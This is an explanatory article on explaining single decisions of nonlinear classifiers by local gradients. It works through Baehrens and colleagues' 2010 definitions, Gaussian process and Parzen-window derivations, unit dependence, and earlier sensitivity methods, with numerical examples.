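# Explaining a single decision of a nonlinear classifier by local gradients

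## What does it mean to explain one decision of a nonlinear classifier?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns a case to one of several classes. For example, it might classify a chemical compound as "mutagenic" or "not mutagenic", or an image of a handwritten digit as "two" or "eight". Its input is a set of numbers called features that describe the case, such as the length of a petal or the darkness of one pixel. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples, and the learned rule can be accurate but very hard to understand. Local gradient explanation helps people understand a single decision of such a model by measuring how the model's output would respond if each feature of the case changed by a tiny amount. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) proposed it in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* to explain the decisions of any classification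 method.

Many classifiers first combine the features into a score, or logit, which can be any real number, and then convert the score into a class probability between 0 and 1. With two features, for example, the score might be s = 2x₁ − x₂. A common conversion is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a score of 4 into about 0.98. If the model predicts the class whenever p exceeds 0.5, the prediction changes at the line s = 0, called the decision boundary. With more features, the boundary is a surface, which bends if the classifier is nonlinear.

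The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its partial derivatives there, each of which is the slope with respect to one variable while the others are held fixed. It points in the direction of steepest increase. The score above has the gradient (2, −1) at every input. The probability p has the gradient p(1 − p) × (2, −1), which is (0.5, −0.25) on the decision boundary and only about (0.035, −0.018) where the score is 4. The entries shrink but their ratio stays the same, so a small change in x₁ always affects the probability twice as much as an equal change in x₂, and in the opposite direction. Linear classifiers are easy to explain because one list of weights applies to every input.

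### Why one ranking of features is not enough

If the score is instead s = x₁x₂, no single list of weights describes it. The gradient is now (x₂, x₁), so raising x₁ raises the score where x₂ is positive and lowers it where x₂ is negative. Over a data set spread evenly around zero, these effects cancel, so the average influence of x₁ is zero even though the score depends on it almost everywhere. A global explanation, which describes the model over all inputs, can miss such a feature, while a local explanation captures it by accounting for one prediction at one input.

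Baehrens and colleagues make the same case with a two-dimensional toy problem. The positive examples form a right-angled triangle, and a classifier learns a probability that changes smoothly from high inside the triangle to low outside. Feature selection methods, which look for the inputs a model needs to predict well across the whole data set, would rate the two features as equally important. That rating is correct, but it is little help to someone who wants to understand the decision at one particular point.

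If the triangle's corners are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (0.5, 0.02) lies just inside the bottom edge. Lowering x₂ by 0.04 moves the point out of the triangle, but shifting x₁ by 0.04 in either direction does not. At (0.02, 0.5), near the left edge, lowering x₁ by 0.04 moves the point out, but shifting x₂ by 0.04 in either direction does not. At (0.49, 0.49), close to the hypotenuse, raising either feature by 0.04 moves the point out. The gradients that Baehrens and colleagues computed follow this pattern. Along each of the two shorter edges, the classification depends almost completely on one feature, while on the hypotenuse and at the corners both contribute. The two features therefore matter equally over the triangle as a whole, but not at a great many of the points in it.

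### Three questions behind "why"

A person who asks why a model classified a compound as mutagenic may want to know any of three things, and the answers can conflict.

A person who asks for an explanation of a decision may want to know what small change to the input would alter the output. A chemist trying to make a promising but toxic compound safer needs to know this, and Baehrens and colleagues had such a user in mind. The gradient of the class probability, which they call the explanation vector, gives this information directly.

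The question may instead be how much each feature contributes to the output. A contribution can only be measured against a reference, such as the feature's absence or another value. For s = 2x₁ − x₂, the score rises from 0 at the input (0, 0) to 3 at (0, −3). All of the rise comes from x₂, so x₁ contributes nothing, even though the score is twice as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, published in the same journal volume as the local-gradient paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) explain a prediction by the contributions of individual feature values. They use tools from coalitional game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

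Finally, the person may want to know whether a feature is really related to the class. A gradient cannot settle that, because it explains what the model does, and the model may be wrong about the data. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge this limit and show it with their triangle example. A linear model cannot reproduce the triangle's outline, and its gradients reflect this error, since a linear score has the same gradient direction at the left edge as on the hypotenuse. They treat this as a consequence of explaining the label the model assigned, which can be done whether or not the classifier is accurate.

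A feature can contribute to a classifier's decision even if it has no bearing on the true class. The project page of *LIME*, a later method of local explanation, gives an example. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, gave a text a probability of about 0.57 for the class "atheism". In the explanation, the words "Host" and "NNTP" (a protocol for transmitting newsgroup posts) had weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both words lowered the probability to roughly 0.31, as expected from the weights, so nearly half of the original probability came from technical terms unrelated to religion.

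### What existed before 2010

The demand for explanations predates most of these classifiers. Expert systems of the 1970s imitated a specialist's reasoning, often with hand-written rules. Users of the medical system MYCIN could ask how it had reached a conclusion or why it was requesting a piece of information, and the system would display the relevant rules. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) describes an experiment from the MYCIN project in which physicians were very reluctant to take a machine's advice without understanding its origin. The review also notes that an explanation of reasoning may include the results a system would have returned if some variables had taken other values, so the sensitivity question arises for expert systems too.

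A decision tree classifies a case through a series of tests, such as whether a flower's petal is longer than some threshold, and each answer determines the next test. The path that one case takes through the tree is a local explanation of its label. A neural network has no such path, because it uses every feature at once.

Statisticians already had sensitivity analysis, but they used it mostly for purposes other than explaining individual predictions. The influence function, which Hampel and colleagues covered in a 1986 book on robust statistics, measures how much removing a single data point shifts an estimate. A large shift marks the point as an outlier. Baehrens and colleagues call their own approach similar in spirit, but they move a data point and see how the prediction changes, instead of removing it to see how the fitted parameters change.

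A more similar approach comes from research on Bayesian belief networks. Such a network is a graph whose nodes stand for uncertain variables (diseases, symptoms, test results) and whose links stand for probabilistic dependencies. A doctor enters a patient's findings, and the network returns updated probabilities for the diseases. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) surveys what decision theory could offer expert systems, including explanation. Baehrens and colleagues credit it with the idea of removing variables from the evidence to see which ones affect the inference. *Explaining Evidential Analyses* (Strat and Lowrance, 1989) also bases an explanation facility on sensitivity analysis, but for systems that reason with belief functions instead of ordinary probabilities.

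Suermondt's 1992 doctoral thesis turned the removal idea into a formula. Let E be all the findings, Eᵢ one of them, and d₁, d₂ and so on the possible values of the variable of interest. The cost of omitting Eᵢ is

H(Eᵢ) = Σⱼ P(dⱼ | E) × log [ P(dⱼ | E) / P(dⱼ | E without Eᵢ) ].

Suppose the full findings give a disease a probability of 0.9. If dropping the blood pressure reading lowers that probability to 0.5, the measure, with natural logarithms, is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If dropping the heart rate lowers it only to 0.85, the measure is about 0.01. Blood pressure was therefore the more influential finding for this patient. The measure is local because the order could reverse for another patient. It is never negative, so it gives the size of a finding's influence but not whether the finding raised or lowered the probability of the disease.

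Suermondt's program INSITE separated supporting findings from conflicting ones and traced the chains of reasoning between findings and conclusion. Suermondt and Cooper (1992) tested it in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* with six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students. Each participant judged ten written cases from surgery, first unaided and then after consulting ALARM, a belief network of 37 nodes that computes the probabilities of anaesthetic emergencies from monitor readings. In half of these consultations, the participant could also call up INSITE's explanations. The share of wrong diagnoses on the participant's list grew after 6 of the 65 consultations without explanations and after none of those with explanations (p = 0.01). Participants with explanations also rated ALARM's medical knowledge somewhat more critically, but the evidence for this is weak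 (p = 0.10).

This is encouraging, and it is stronger evidence than many later explanation methods have, but the study's design limits what we can conclude. Suermondt and Cooper had made sure that ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first in every case, so better judgement meant closer agreement with the program. The study therefore didn't test whether an explanation would help a doctor notice that ALARM was wrong, which is arguably the main reason to want one.

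For neural networks, Féraud and Clérot (2002) varied one feature over a chosen interval, held all others fixed, and recorded how the output changed for clusters of test points. Lemaire and Féraud (2007) did much the same for individual cases. Baehrens and colleagues object that this procedure cannot measure interactions between features. In the triangle example, the point (−0.02, −0.02) lies just outside the right-angled corner. Changing only x₁ or only x₂ cannot bring it inside, because the other coordinate stays below zero. Someone who varied each feature separately and looked for a change of label would therefore conclude that neither matters, even though raising both by 0.04 moves the point inside.

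Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) instead measured how a model's prediction for a case changed when they omitted a given feature. They expressed the change as a difference of probabilities, a log-odds ratio or a difference in information. A trained classifier requires a value for every feature, so omitting one means either retraining the classifier without it, which is slow, or substituting a neutral value estimated from prior knowledge of the feature's distribution, which introduces an assumption.

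Omitting one feature at a time can also miss features that matter. If a model outputs "yes" whenever x₁ or x₂ is present, and both are present, dropping either one changes nothing, so both receive zero credit. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2008), in *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances*, tested the omission method extensively, reported several shortcomings and proposed a replacement based on interactions between attributes. According to Baehrens and colleagues, the replacement compares predictions for every subset of features. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko turned to a sampling approximation in their 2010 paper.

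In the abstract of *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens and colleagues overstate their case when they call decision trees the only method then able to explain a single prediction. Their related-work section describes Lemaire and Féraud's case-by-case sweeps, as well as the omission methods that Robnik-Šikonja, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had applied to individual predictions of nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and neural networks. That section is a better guide than the abstract to what was new in 2010.

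That section describes two differences. One is that gradients work directly on continuous features, while some of the other frameworks start from binary features and may need to bin continuous measurements first. This is an advantage over belief networks, which typically work with discrete values. Someone has to decide where a "low" blood pressure ends and a "normal" one begins, and the explanation depends on that choice. But Lemaire and Féraud use a sweep over an interval, which needs no bins either, so this difference does little to set the gradient apart from their work.

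The other claimed difference is that the gradient allows changes in any direction, meaning any weighted combination of features, where earlier methods varied one feature at a time or left out a set. At the point outside the triangle's corner this helps. A smooth class probability has a gradient with two positive entries there, and the arrow points diagonally into the triangle. But each entry is still the slope for one feature with the others held fixed. For a small step that changes x₁ by ε₁ and x₂ by ε₂, the probability changes by approximately

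ε₁ × ∂p/∂x₁ + ε₂ × ∂p/∂x₂,

which is the effect of changing x₁ alone plus the effect of changing x₂ alone. The gradient puts all features on one scale and combines them into a single best direction, which a set of separate sweeps does not do. It cannot register an interaction in the strict sense, where two changes together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. For that one needs second derivatives.

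## How is the explanation computed when the classifier gives a probability?

If a classifier outputs a class probability that varies smoothly with the features, the explanation is the derivative of that probability with respect to the features, taken at the case being explained. Baehrens and colleagues give two definitions, one for any number of classes and one for exactly two. For classifiers that output only a label, they add a third, which uses the derivative of an approximation to the classifier.

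Definition 1 concerns the Bayes classifier, the ideal rule that assigns each input to its most probable class under the true distribution of the data. Write Y for the true class, X for the features and g*(x) for the class that this rule assigns to x. The explanation vector of a case x₀ is

ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g*(x₀) | X = x), taken at x = x₀.

The label stays fixed at the one assigned to x₀, and the derivative measures how the probability that this label is wrong changes with the features. A positive entry means that raising the feature makes the assigned label less probable, so the vector points away from the assigned class. The journal version has g*(x) where the preprint by Baehrens and colleagues has g*(x₀). The two give the same derivative except on the decision boundary, where the label changes as x moves and the journal's expression generally has a kink and therefore no derivative.

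Nobody has the true distribution, so Definition 2 uses the probability that a trained model gives. With two classes, +1 and −1, let p(x) be the model's probability for +1. Then

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), taken at x = x₀.

This vector points towards higher probability of the positive class, whichever label the case has.

The explanation can be defined as the gradient of p, the probability of the positive label, or as the gradient of the probability that the assigned label is wrong. The two definitions agree when the assigned label is negative, because the probability that it is wrong is then p. If the assigned label is positive, that probability is 1 − p and its gradient is −∇p, so the two explanations have opposite signs.

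Suppose a model computes the score s = x₁² + x₂ − 1 and converts it to p with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), as before. At the input (1, 0.5) the score is 0.5 and p is 0.622, so the model predicts the positive class. The slope of p with respect to the score is p(1 − p) = 0.235, and the gradient of the score is (2x₁, 1) = (2, 1). Multiplying them gives

η = (0.470, 0.235).

With the model's probability in place of the true one, Definition 1 gives (−0.470, −0.235) at (1, 0.5), so x₁ has twice the influence of x₂ there. At (0.5, 0.5), p is 0.438, so the label is negative, and both definitions give (0.246, 0.246), which means the two features have equal influence.

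Definition 1 is useful for finding how to change a decision, because its vector always points away from the current class. However, it makes cases harder to compare. Suppose adding some chemical group raises the probability of mutagenicity for two compounds, one labelled mutagenic and the other not. Under Definition 1, the group has a negative entry for the mutagenic compound and a positive entry for the other, so their average could be near zero. Both entries are positive under Definition 2.

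With three or more classes, ζ shows how to leave a class but not which class would take its place. One can instead differentiate the probability of each class separately. Seitz (2022), in *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models*, works this out for models that compute one score per class and convert the scores with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. If class c has probability p_c and its score has slope f′_c with respect to some feature, the slope of the probability is

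p_c × (f′_c − Σⱼ pⱼ f′ⱼ).

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the score slopes. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and score slopes 1, 2 and 0. The average slope is 1.1, so the most probable class has a gradient entry of 0.5 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.05. Raising the feature raises that class's score but lowers its probability, because another class's score rises faster.

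### Small steps and large ones

At (1, 0.5), the rise in p predicted from the gradient when x₁ increases by 0.1 is 0.1 × 0.470 = 0.047. The actual rise is 0.048, from 0.622 to 0.670. The gap comes from the curvature of p and shrinks roughly with the square of the step. It is about 0.0009 for a step of 0.1 and about 0.00001 for a step of 0.01.

The gradient can be inaccurate for large steps. In medical and economic statistics, such derivatives are called marginal effects, and people often read them as the effect of raising a feature by one unit. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, warn against this reading and plot a case in which the error is almost as large as the actual change. In the running example, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 increases p by 0.348, to 0.971. The gradient predicts an increase of 0.470, which would give a probability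 of 1.09.

Scholbeck and colleagues advise reporting the change in the prediction for a chosen step instead of using derivatives. This change is exact for any model, and it suits a chemist who already has a particular modification in mind. But someone has to choose the step for every feature, and a long step may end in a region without training data, where the model's output is unreliable. The change also doesn't show how the prediction varies between the two ends of the step, so they add a measure of how far it departs from a straight line between them. Computing the gradient requires no choice of step, although interpreting it does. The gradient remains better for scanning hundreds of features when nobody has a specific change in mind.

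The gradient η also gives the direction in which p increases fastest. For a short step ε, the change in p is approximately the dot product of η and ε, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Among steps of equal length, this is largest when ε points in the same direction as η. At (1, 0.5), this direction is about 27 degrees from the x₁ axis, and the slope of p along it is the length of η, 0.525.

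Baehrens and colleagues describe the normalised explanation vector as the step of length one that changes the probability most. This is exact only in the limit of short steps. For a step of length one from (1, 0.5), the best direction is about 14 degrees from the x₁ axis, because the score rises more and more steeply as x₁ grows.

### What "steepest" presupposes

Suppose someone records x₁ in units ten times smaller, such as millimetres instead of centimetres. The input becomes (10, 0.5), and the model, rewritten for the new units, gives the same probability. One new unit is a tenth of an old one, so the entry for x₁ falls from 0.470 to 0.047, while the entry for x₂ stays at 0.235. The change of units therefore makes x₂ the more influential feature instead of x₁.

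Changing the units does not affect predictions about any particular change in a feature. Lengthening x₁ by one millimetre raises p by about 0.047, just as lengthening it by 0.1 centimetres did. But the comparison between features does depend on the units, because it compares the effect of one unit of x₁ with that of one unit of x₂.

Changing the units also changes the steepest direction itself, not just its coordinates. In the new units the gradient is (0.047, 0.235). Converted back to the old units, a step in this direction changes x₂ by 50 for every unit of change in x₁, so the arrow lies about 89 degrees from the x₁ axis instead of 27. Two people using the same model for the same case, one measuring in centimetres and the other in millimetres, would therefore get different advice on the quickest way to raise the probability.

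The reason is that "steepest" means the greatest rise per unit of distance, and a list of features does not come with a distance. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, explain the problem with a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contour lines of a map. If a wicked hotelier has supplied a sheared map, the same procedure gives a different route. Their subject is how synapses might change so as to reduce some cost, but the mathematics carries over. If the squared length of a step ε is εᵀGε for some positive definite matrix G, which may vary from point to point, the direction of steepest ascent is

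G⁻¹ ∇p.

The ordinary gradient corresponds to setting G to the identity matrix. Measuring x₁ in millimetres is equivalent to keeping the old units and defining the squared length of a step as 100ε₁² + ε₂², which changes (0.470, 0.235) to (0.0047, 0.235). Physical space determines the right distance on a mountain, but nothing comparable determines how many millimetres of petal are equivalent to one additional nitrogen group in a molecule.

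The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Baehrens and colleagues normalise their flower and molecule data with the training mean and variance. Each gradient entry then gives the rate of change per standard deviation of its feature, and equals the original entry times that standard deviation. If x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.2 and x₂ of 1, the standardised entries at (1, 0.5) are 0.094 and 0.235. Starting from millimetres gives the same numbers, so standardising removes the dependence on units.

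Standardising makes the ranking depend on the training sample. If the standard deviation of x₁ were 0.8, the entry for x₁ would be 0.376 and x₁ would rank first, even with the same function p and the same case. Surace and colleagues object that dividing each variable by its mean or maximum only replaces one arbitrary constant with another. This objection is a little too strong for standard deviations, which at least measure the typical difference between cases. But a typical difference in one feature may be harder to bring about than a typical difference in another. Standardising also ignores correlation. If two measurements nearly always rise together, a change in one alone is unusual, and a distance that took this into account would give yet another steepest direction.

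Counts cause a further difficulty because a gradient entry describes a change far smaller than any a chemist could make. If a chemical group occurs once in 1% of compounds and never in the rest, its count has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so adding one group to a molecule is a step of about ten standard deviations.

Another way to avoid units is to multiply each slope by the feature's value. Seitz points out that in a linear model this product, unlike the coefficient alone, is robust to differences in scale. At (1, 0.5) the products are 0.470 and 0.118 in either set of units. But the product depends on where the scale has its zero. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the product is almost twice as large on the Fahrenheit scale, even after the slope has been converted. The product is also closer to a measure of contribution than of sensitivity.

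### The Gaussian process classifier

The derivative takes one line to work out for the logistic example. Baehrens and colleagues work out the derivative for Gaussian process classifiers. They chose these classifiers because the models perform well in drug discovery, give class probabilities directly, and have closed-form gradients when the kernel is differentiable.

A Gaussian process classifier uses a probability distribution over score functions instead of a single function (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005, *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*). Before training, the score at every input has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so each class has a probability of one half. A function k(x, x′), called the kernel, gives the covariance between the scores at two inputs. With the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−w‖x − x′‖²), nearby inputs tend to have similar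 scores, and the correlation falls towards zero with distance at a rate set by w. Training makes the score functions that agree with the labels more probable.

The updated distribution is no longer Gaussian and has no convenient formula. Baehrens and colleagues approximate it by expectation propagation, which replaces the effect of each training label with a Gaussian factor and adjusts these factors in turn until the means and variances match. The mean score at a new input x is then a weighted sum of kernels, one for each training point xᵢ:

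f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

A positive weight αᵢ raises the score near xᵢ and a negative one lowers it. The variance of the score is

v(x) = k(x, x) − κᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹κ,

where κ lists the kernel values between x and each training point, K holds the kernel values among the training points, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of variances from the approximation. The variance is small near training points and grows with distance from them.

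To convert a score into a probability, the model uses the probit function Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. It is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one near zero. Averaging Φ over the uncertain score gives

p(x) = Φ(z), with z = f(x)/√(1 + v(x)).

A large variance shrinks z and so moves the probability towards one half.

The derivative of Φ is the normal density φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π). Applying the chain rule, and differentiating the quotient z, gives

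∇p = φ(z) × [ ∇f/√(1 + v) − ½ f ∇v/(1 + v)^(3/2) ].

It remains to differentiate the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, the slope with respect to feature j is −2w k(x, xᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ), so

∂f/∂xⱼ = −2w Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ).

Each training point with a positive weight contributes an arrow from x towards itself, and each one with a negative weight contributes an arrow directly away from itself. The gradient of the mean score is the sum of these arrows. For the variance,

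∂v/∂xⱼ = ∂k(x, x)/∂xⱼ − 2κᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹ ∂κ/∂xⱼ,

and for the Gaussian kernel k(x, x) is always 1, so its derivative vanishes.

The term of ∇p containing ∇f measures how the mean score changes, and the term containing ∇v measures how the model's certainty changes. Moving to a region of higher variance lowers the probability towards one half where f is positive and raises it towards one half where f is negative. On the decision boundary, f is zero and the variance has no effect on the probability. The gradients of the score and the probability were parallel in the logistic example, but here they need not be. A feature can receive a sizeable entry simply because changing it moves the case away from the training data, and not because the feature is evidence for the positive class.

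Suppose a model has one feature, w = ½, and a single training point at x = 0 with the label −1. Expectation propagation gives f(x) = −0.564 k(x, 0) and v(x) = 1 − 0.318 k(x, 0)². At x = 1, the mean score is −0.342, the variance is 0.883 and p is 0.402. The slope of p there is 0.102, of which 0.096 comes from the mean and 0.006 from the variance. Because the slope is positive, the arrow points to the right, away from the negative example.

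The choice of approximation affects the explanation. Kuss and Rasmussen compare expectation propagation with Laplace's method, which centres its Gaussian on the peak of the true distribution. They find that Laplace's method systematically underestimates the size of the scores and gives overcautious probabilities. For the single training point, Laplace's method gives a mean score of −0.51 at x = 0 instead of −0.56, and the slope of the mean score is about 10% smaller everywhere.

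Seitz uses the logistic function instead of the probit and makes more use of the model's uncertainty. The derivative of a Gaussian process is itself a Gaussian process, so the slope of the score has a mean and a variance. At x = 1 in the example above, the slope has a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.94, so the probability that it is positive is only about 0.64. The single vector of Definition 2 does not show this uncertainty. Seitz obtains the full distribution of the explanation for regression. For classification, the integrals have no exact solution, and he approximates only the mean, which equals the gradient of the averaged probability. Estimating the uncertainty of a classifier's explanation, which would be the more useful addition, therefore still requires sampling, which Seitz considers slow for inputs with many features.

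### Far from the training data

With the Gaussian kernel, every kernel value approaches zero as x moves away from the training points, so the mean score goes to zero, the variance returns to its starting value and p returns to one half. If the nearest training points are negative, p is below one half near them and rises toward one half as x moves away. The gradient then points away from all the data, including the positive examples.

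Adding a positive training point at x = −3 to the one-feature model hardly changes the figures for the right-hand side. At x = 3, p is 0.498 and its slope is about 0.005, a twentieth of the slope at x = 1. The arrow still points right, although the only positive example lies to the left. Moving in the arrow's direction raises the probability towards one half but never above it.

Baehrens and colleagues found this in their triangle example. When they drew all the arrows at equal length, those in the right-hand corner of the plot pointed away from the triangle, but at their true length these arrows were too short to see. They conclude that one can still find the most influential features by looking for the entries with the largest absolute values.

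This answer works for someone who compares many cases, because the misleading vectors are too short to affect the comparison. It works less well for someone with only one case. Even a tiny vector has a largest entry, and a program that normalises explanations before displaying them will make that entry look as important as the largest entry of a long vector. A short vector also doesn't prove that the case is far from the data, because gradients can vanish deep inside a class too. The variance is a better warning sign. In the one-feature model, it is 0.883 at x = 1 and 0.99996 at x = 3, and it would be 1 if there were no data.

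### Faithful explanations of faulty models

The earlier linear model of the triangle, whose gradients faithfully reflect its errors, is a Gaussian process classifier with the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′. In the plot by Baehrens and colleagues, its probabilities stay between about 0.1 and 0.5.

Baehrens and colleagues also try a rational quadratic kernel, which behaves like a mixture of Gaussian kernels of different widths, and deliberately give one of its parameters a poor value. The arrows wobble where the model's surface has small bumps, but they note that the trend towards the triangle remains clear. However, the vertical axis of the model's plot runs only from about 0.303 to 0.304, so the model scarcely distinguishes the inside of the triangle from the outside, and with a threshold of one half it labels every point negative. The arrows look informative only because they are drawn long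 enough to see. An explanation should therefore show the probability and the length of the gradient next to the arrow, because direction alone can make a nearly useless model look as if it had learned the right shape.

In another example, Baehrens and colleagues add two outliers to the training data of a classifier with a Gaussian kernel. The outliers change the model and its gradients in a surrounding region whose size depends on the kernel width. Baehrens and colleagues observe that the gradient is more sensitive to a nearby outlier than the prediction is, because the gradient is a derivative. A bump of height h and width b changes the prediction by at most h, but the slope by an amount on the order of h/b, which is large if the bump is narrow.

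In the logistic example, suppose that a negative outlier at (1.05, 0.5) has left a small Gaussian dent in p, 0.05 deep at its centre and with a standard deviation of 0.05. At (1, 0.5) the dent lowers p from 0.622 to 0.592, which leaves the label unchanged and which few users would notice. But p now decreases towards the dent, so the entry for x₁ changes sign, from 0.470 to −0.137, and x₁ goes from being the more influential feature to the less influential one.

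Baehrens and colleagues reply that the model itself is wrong around an outlier, and the gradient only reflects this error. This is true, but the outlier barely changes the prediction, so the prediction gives a user no reason to suspect a fault. They also note that one outlier does not affect their histograms of gradients over thousands of test compounds, but such a histogram does not explain a single decision. For that, they propose averaging the gradients over a small box around the input, which smooths out the outlier's effect if the box is wide enough.

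## How is it computed when the classifier gives only a label?

Definition 2 requires a class probability that varies smoothly with the features, and many classifiers don't supply one. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier assigns a case the most common label among the k training points closest to it. With k = 4, the share of neighbours in a class can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. As the case moves, this share stays constant until one neighbour replaces another, and then it may jump. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps.

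A support vector machine does compute a smooth score,

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b,

which has the same form as the mean score of a Gaussian process plus a constant b. The label is the sign of the score. The obvious move is to differentiate f, but Baehrens and colleagues show in a one-dimensional example that this derivative can point the wrong way. With a Gaussian kernel the score flattens out far from the training data, as it does for a Gaussian process.

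Suppose a support vector machine has one negative training point at x = 0, one positive training point at x = 2, and the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Training gives the points weights of about −1.16 and 1.16, with b = 0. At x = −2 the score is −0.156 and its slope is −0.311, so the score rises as x moves left, although the only positive example lies to the right. The slope has the wrong sign everywhere to the left of about x = −0.2. Its magnitude at x = −2 is still more than a fifth of the slope at the decision boundary, which is 1.40.

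In a footnote, Baehrens and colleagues mention an alternative from Platt (1999), which converts the scores of a support vector machine into class probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve to them. The gradient of this probability is parallel to that of the score, as in the logistic example, so at x = −2 it still points left. Platt's method also needs the score, which a user who sees only labels doesn't have. Later researchers rewrote such classifiers as neural networks, but the 2010 proposal leaves the classifier as it is and uses only its inputs and outputs.

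### Imitating the classifier with a Parzen window

Baehrens and colleagues propose building a surrogate, a second classifier that imitates the labels of the first and has a differentiable class probability. They name Gaussian processes and logistic regression as possible surrogates but choose Parzen windows, which estimate a density by placing a smooth bump on every data point.

Call the original classifier g. The procedure starts by giving every training point xᵢ the label g(xᵢ), which may differ from its true label, since the aim is to imitate g and not to correct it. Each point then receives a Gaussian bump of width σ,

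k(x − xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).

At any input x, the surrogate's probability for a class is the sum of the bumps on points with that label, divided by the sum of all the bumps. The surrogate labels x with the most probable class. To choose the width σ, one tries different values and keeps the one for which the surrogate's labels differ from g's on the fewest test points.

Definition 3 then applies Definition 1 to the surrogate. For a case z,

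ζ̂(z) = ∂/∂x p̂(Y ≠ g(z) | x), taken at x = z,

where p̂ is the surrogate's probability. The label in this formula comes from g even if the surrogate would label z differently.

Baehrens and colleagues write out the derivative as a difference of products of sums. It simplifies to

ζ̂(z) = q(1 − q) × (m_other − m_same)/σ².

Here q is the surrogate's probability that the label g(z) is wrong. m_same is the average position of the training points that share z's label, each weighted by the height of its bump at z, and m_other is the same average for the points with other labels. The explanation is therefore an arrow from nearby points with the same label towards nearby points with other labels. It is long where the surrogate's probabilities are close to even and short where one label has most of the probability.

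Suppose g labels a point at 0 as class A and a point at 2 as class B, and the case to explain is at 0.5. Each class has one point, so the two averages are 0 and 2 for any width σ. For σ = 1, the bumps at 0.5 have heights exp(−0.125) = 0.882 and exp(−1.125) = 0.325, so the probability of B is 0.325/1.207 = 0.269. Its derivative is 0.269 × 0.731 × 2 = 0.393, which is positive, so moving right makes class A less probable.

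The surrogate also corrects the support vector machine's error at x = −2. Both bumps are low there, but the one at 2 is far lower, so the probability of B is 0.0025. Its slope is 0.0049, so the arrow is short but points to the right. Far from the data, the surrogate becomes more certain because it depends only on the ratio of the two sums, whereas the Gaussian process's probability returns to one half.

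### Choosing the width

With σ = 0.25 the derivative at 0.5 falls from 0.393 to about 0.0000036. The table gives the derivative at 0.5 and at the decision boundary, x = 1, for four widths.

| Width σ | Probability of B at 0.5 | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000036 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.141 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.393 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.123 | 0.125 |

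The surrogate's boundary lies at x = 1 in every row. If g's boundary is there too, all four surrogates reproduce g's labels, so counting disagreements gives no reason to prefer one width, even though the slopes at 0.5 differ by a factor of about 100,000.

Unequal numbers of points can make the criterion favour narrow windows. If class B has ten points at 2 instead of a single point, and the boundary of g stays at 1, the extra bumps push the surrogate's boundary left, to −0.15 for σ = 1 but only to 0.93 for σ = 0.25. The wide window then mislabels the case at 0.5, while the narrow one labels it correctly but has almost no gradient there.

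Baehrens and colleagues found the same conflict in an appendix, where they imitate a support vector machine trained on two-dimensional data with curved class boundaries. The window width that best matched the machine's labels gave useful arrows along the boundaries but zero vectors inside the classes. They note that this resembles the piecewise flat classifier most accurately, but recommend a larger width in practice so that the arrows inside a class point towards its border. When they made the window too wide, only two directions remained and some arrows pointed the wrong way.

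The two directions follow from the simplified formula. In a very wide window, all bumps have nearly the same height, so m_same and m_other approach the plain averages of the classes. Every arrow is then parallel to the line between these averages, with opposite directions for the two labels, so the method gives a global explanation.

The recommendation to widen the window is sensible, but it abandons the rule for choosing σ without replacing it. A zero vector deep inside a class is correct, because a tiny change there would not alter the label. A wider window gives a coarser explanation, the direction in which the other class lies, and someone has to decide how coarse that explanation should be.

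### What matching labels cannot guarantee

The width can change the ranking of features as well as the length of the arrow. Suppose g assigns class A to one point at (0, 0), and class B to one point at (2, 0) and three points at (0, 3). With a width of σ = 0.5, the explanation at (0, 0) is (0.0027, 0.0000005), so x₂ has almost no effect. This is because the bump from the nearest class B point is far higher there than the other three combined. With σ = 1.5, the explanation is (0.11, 0.16), and x₂ matters more than x₁. The surrogates for both widths give all five points the same labels as g.

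Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that two classifiers that agree on all labels receive exactly the same explanation under Definition 3. This holds even if one gives a case a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99, or if one has a score that rises steeply in x₁ and the other a score that rises steeply in x₂. The classifiers need to agree only on the case itself and on the points used to build and tune the surrogate.

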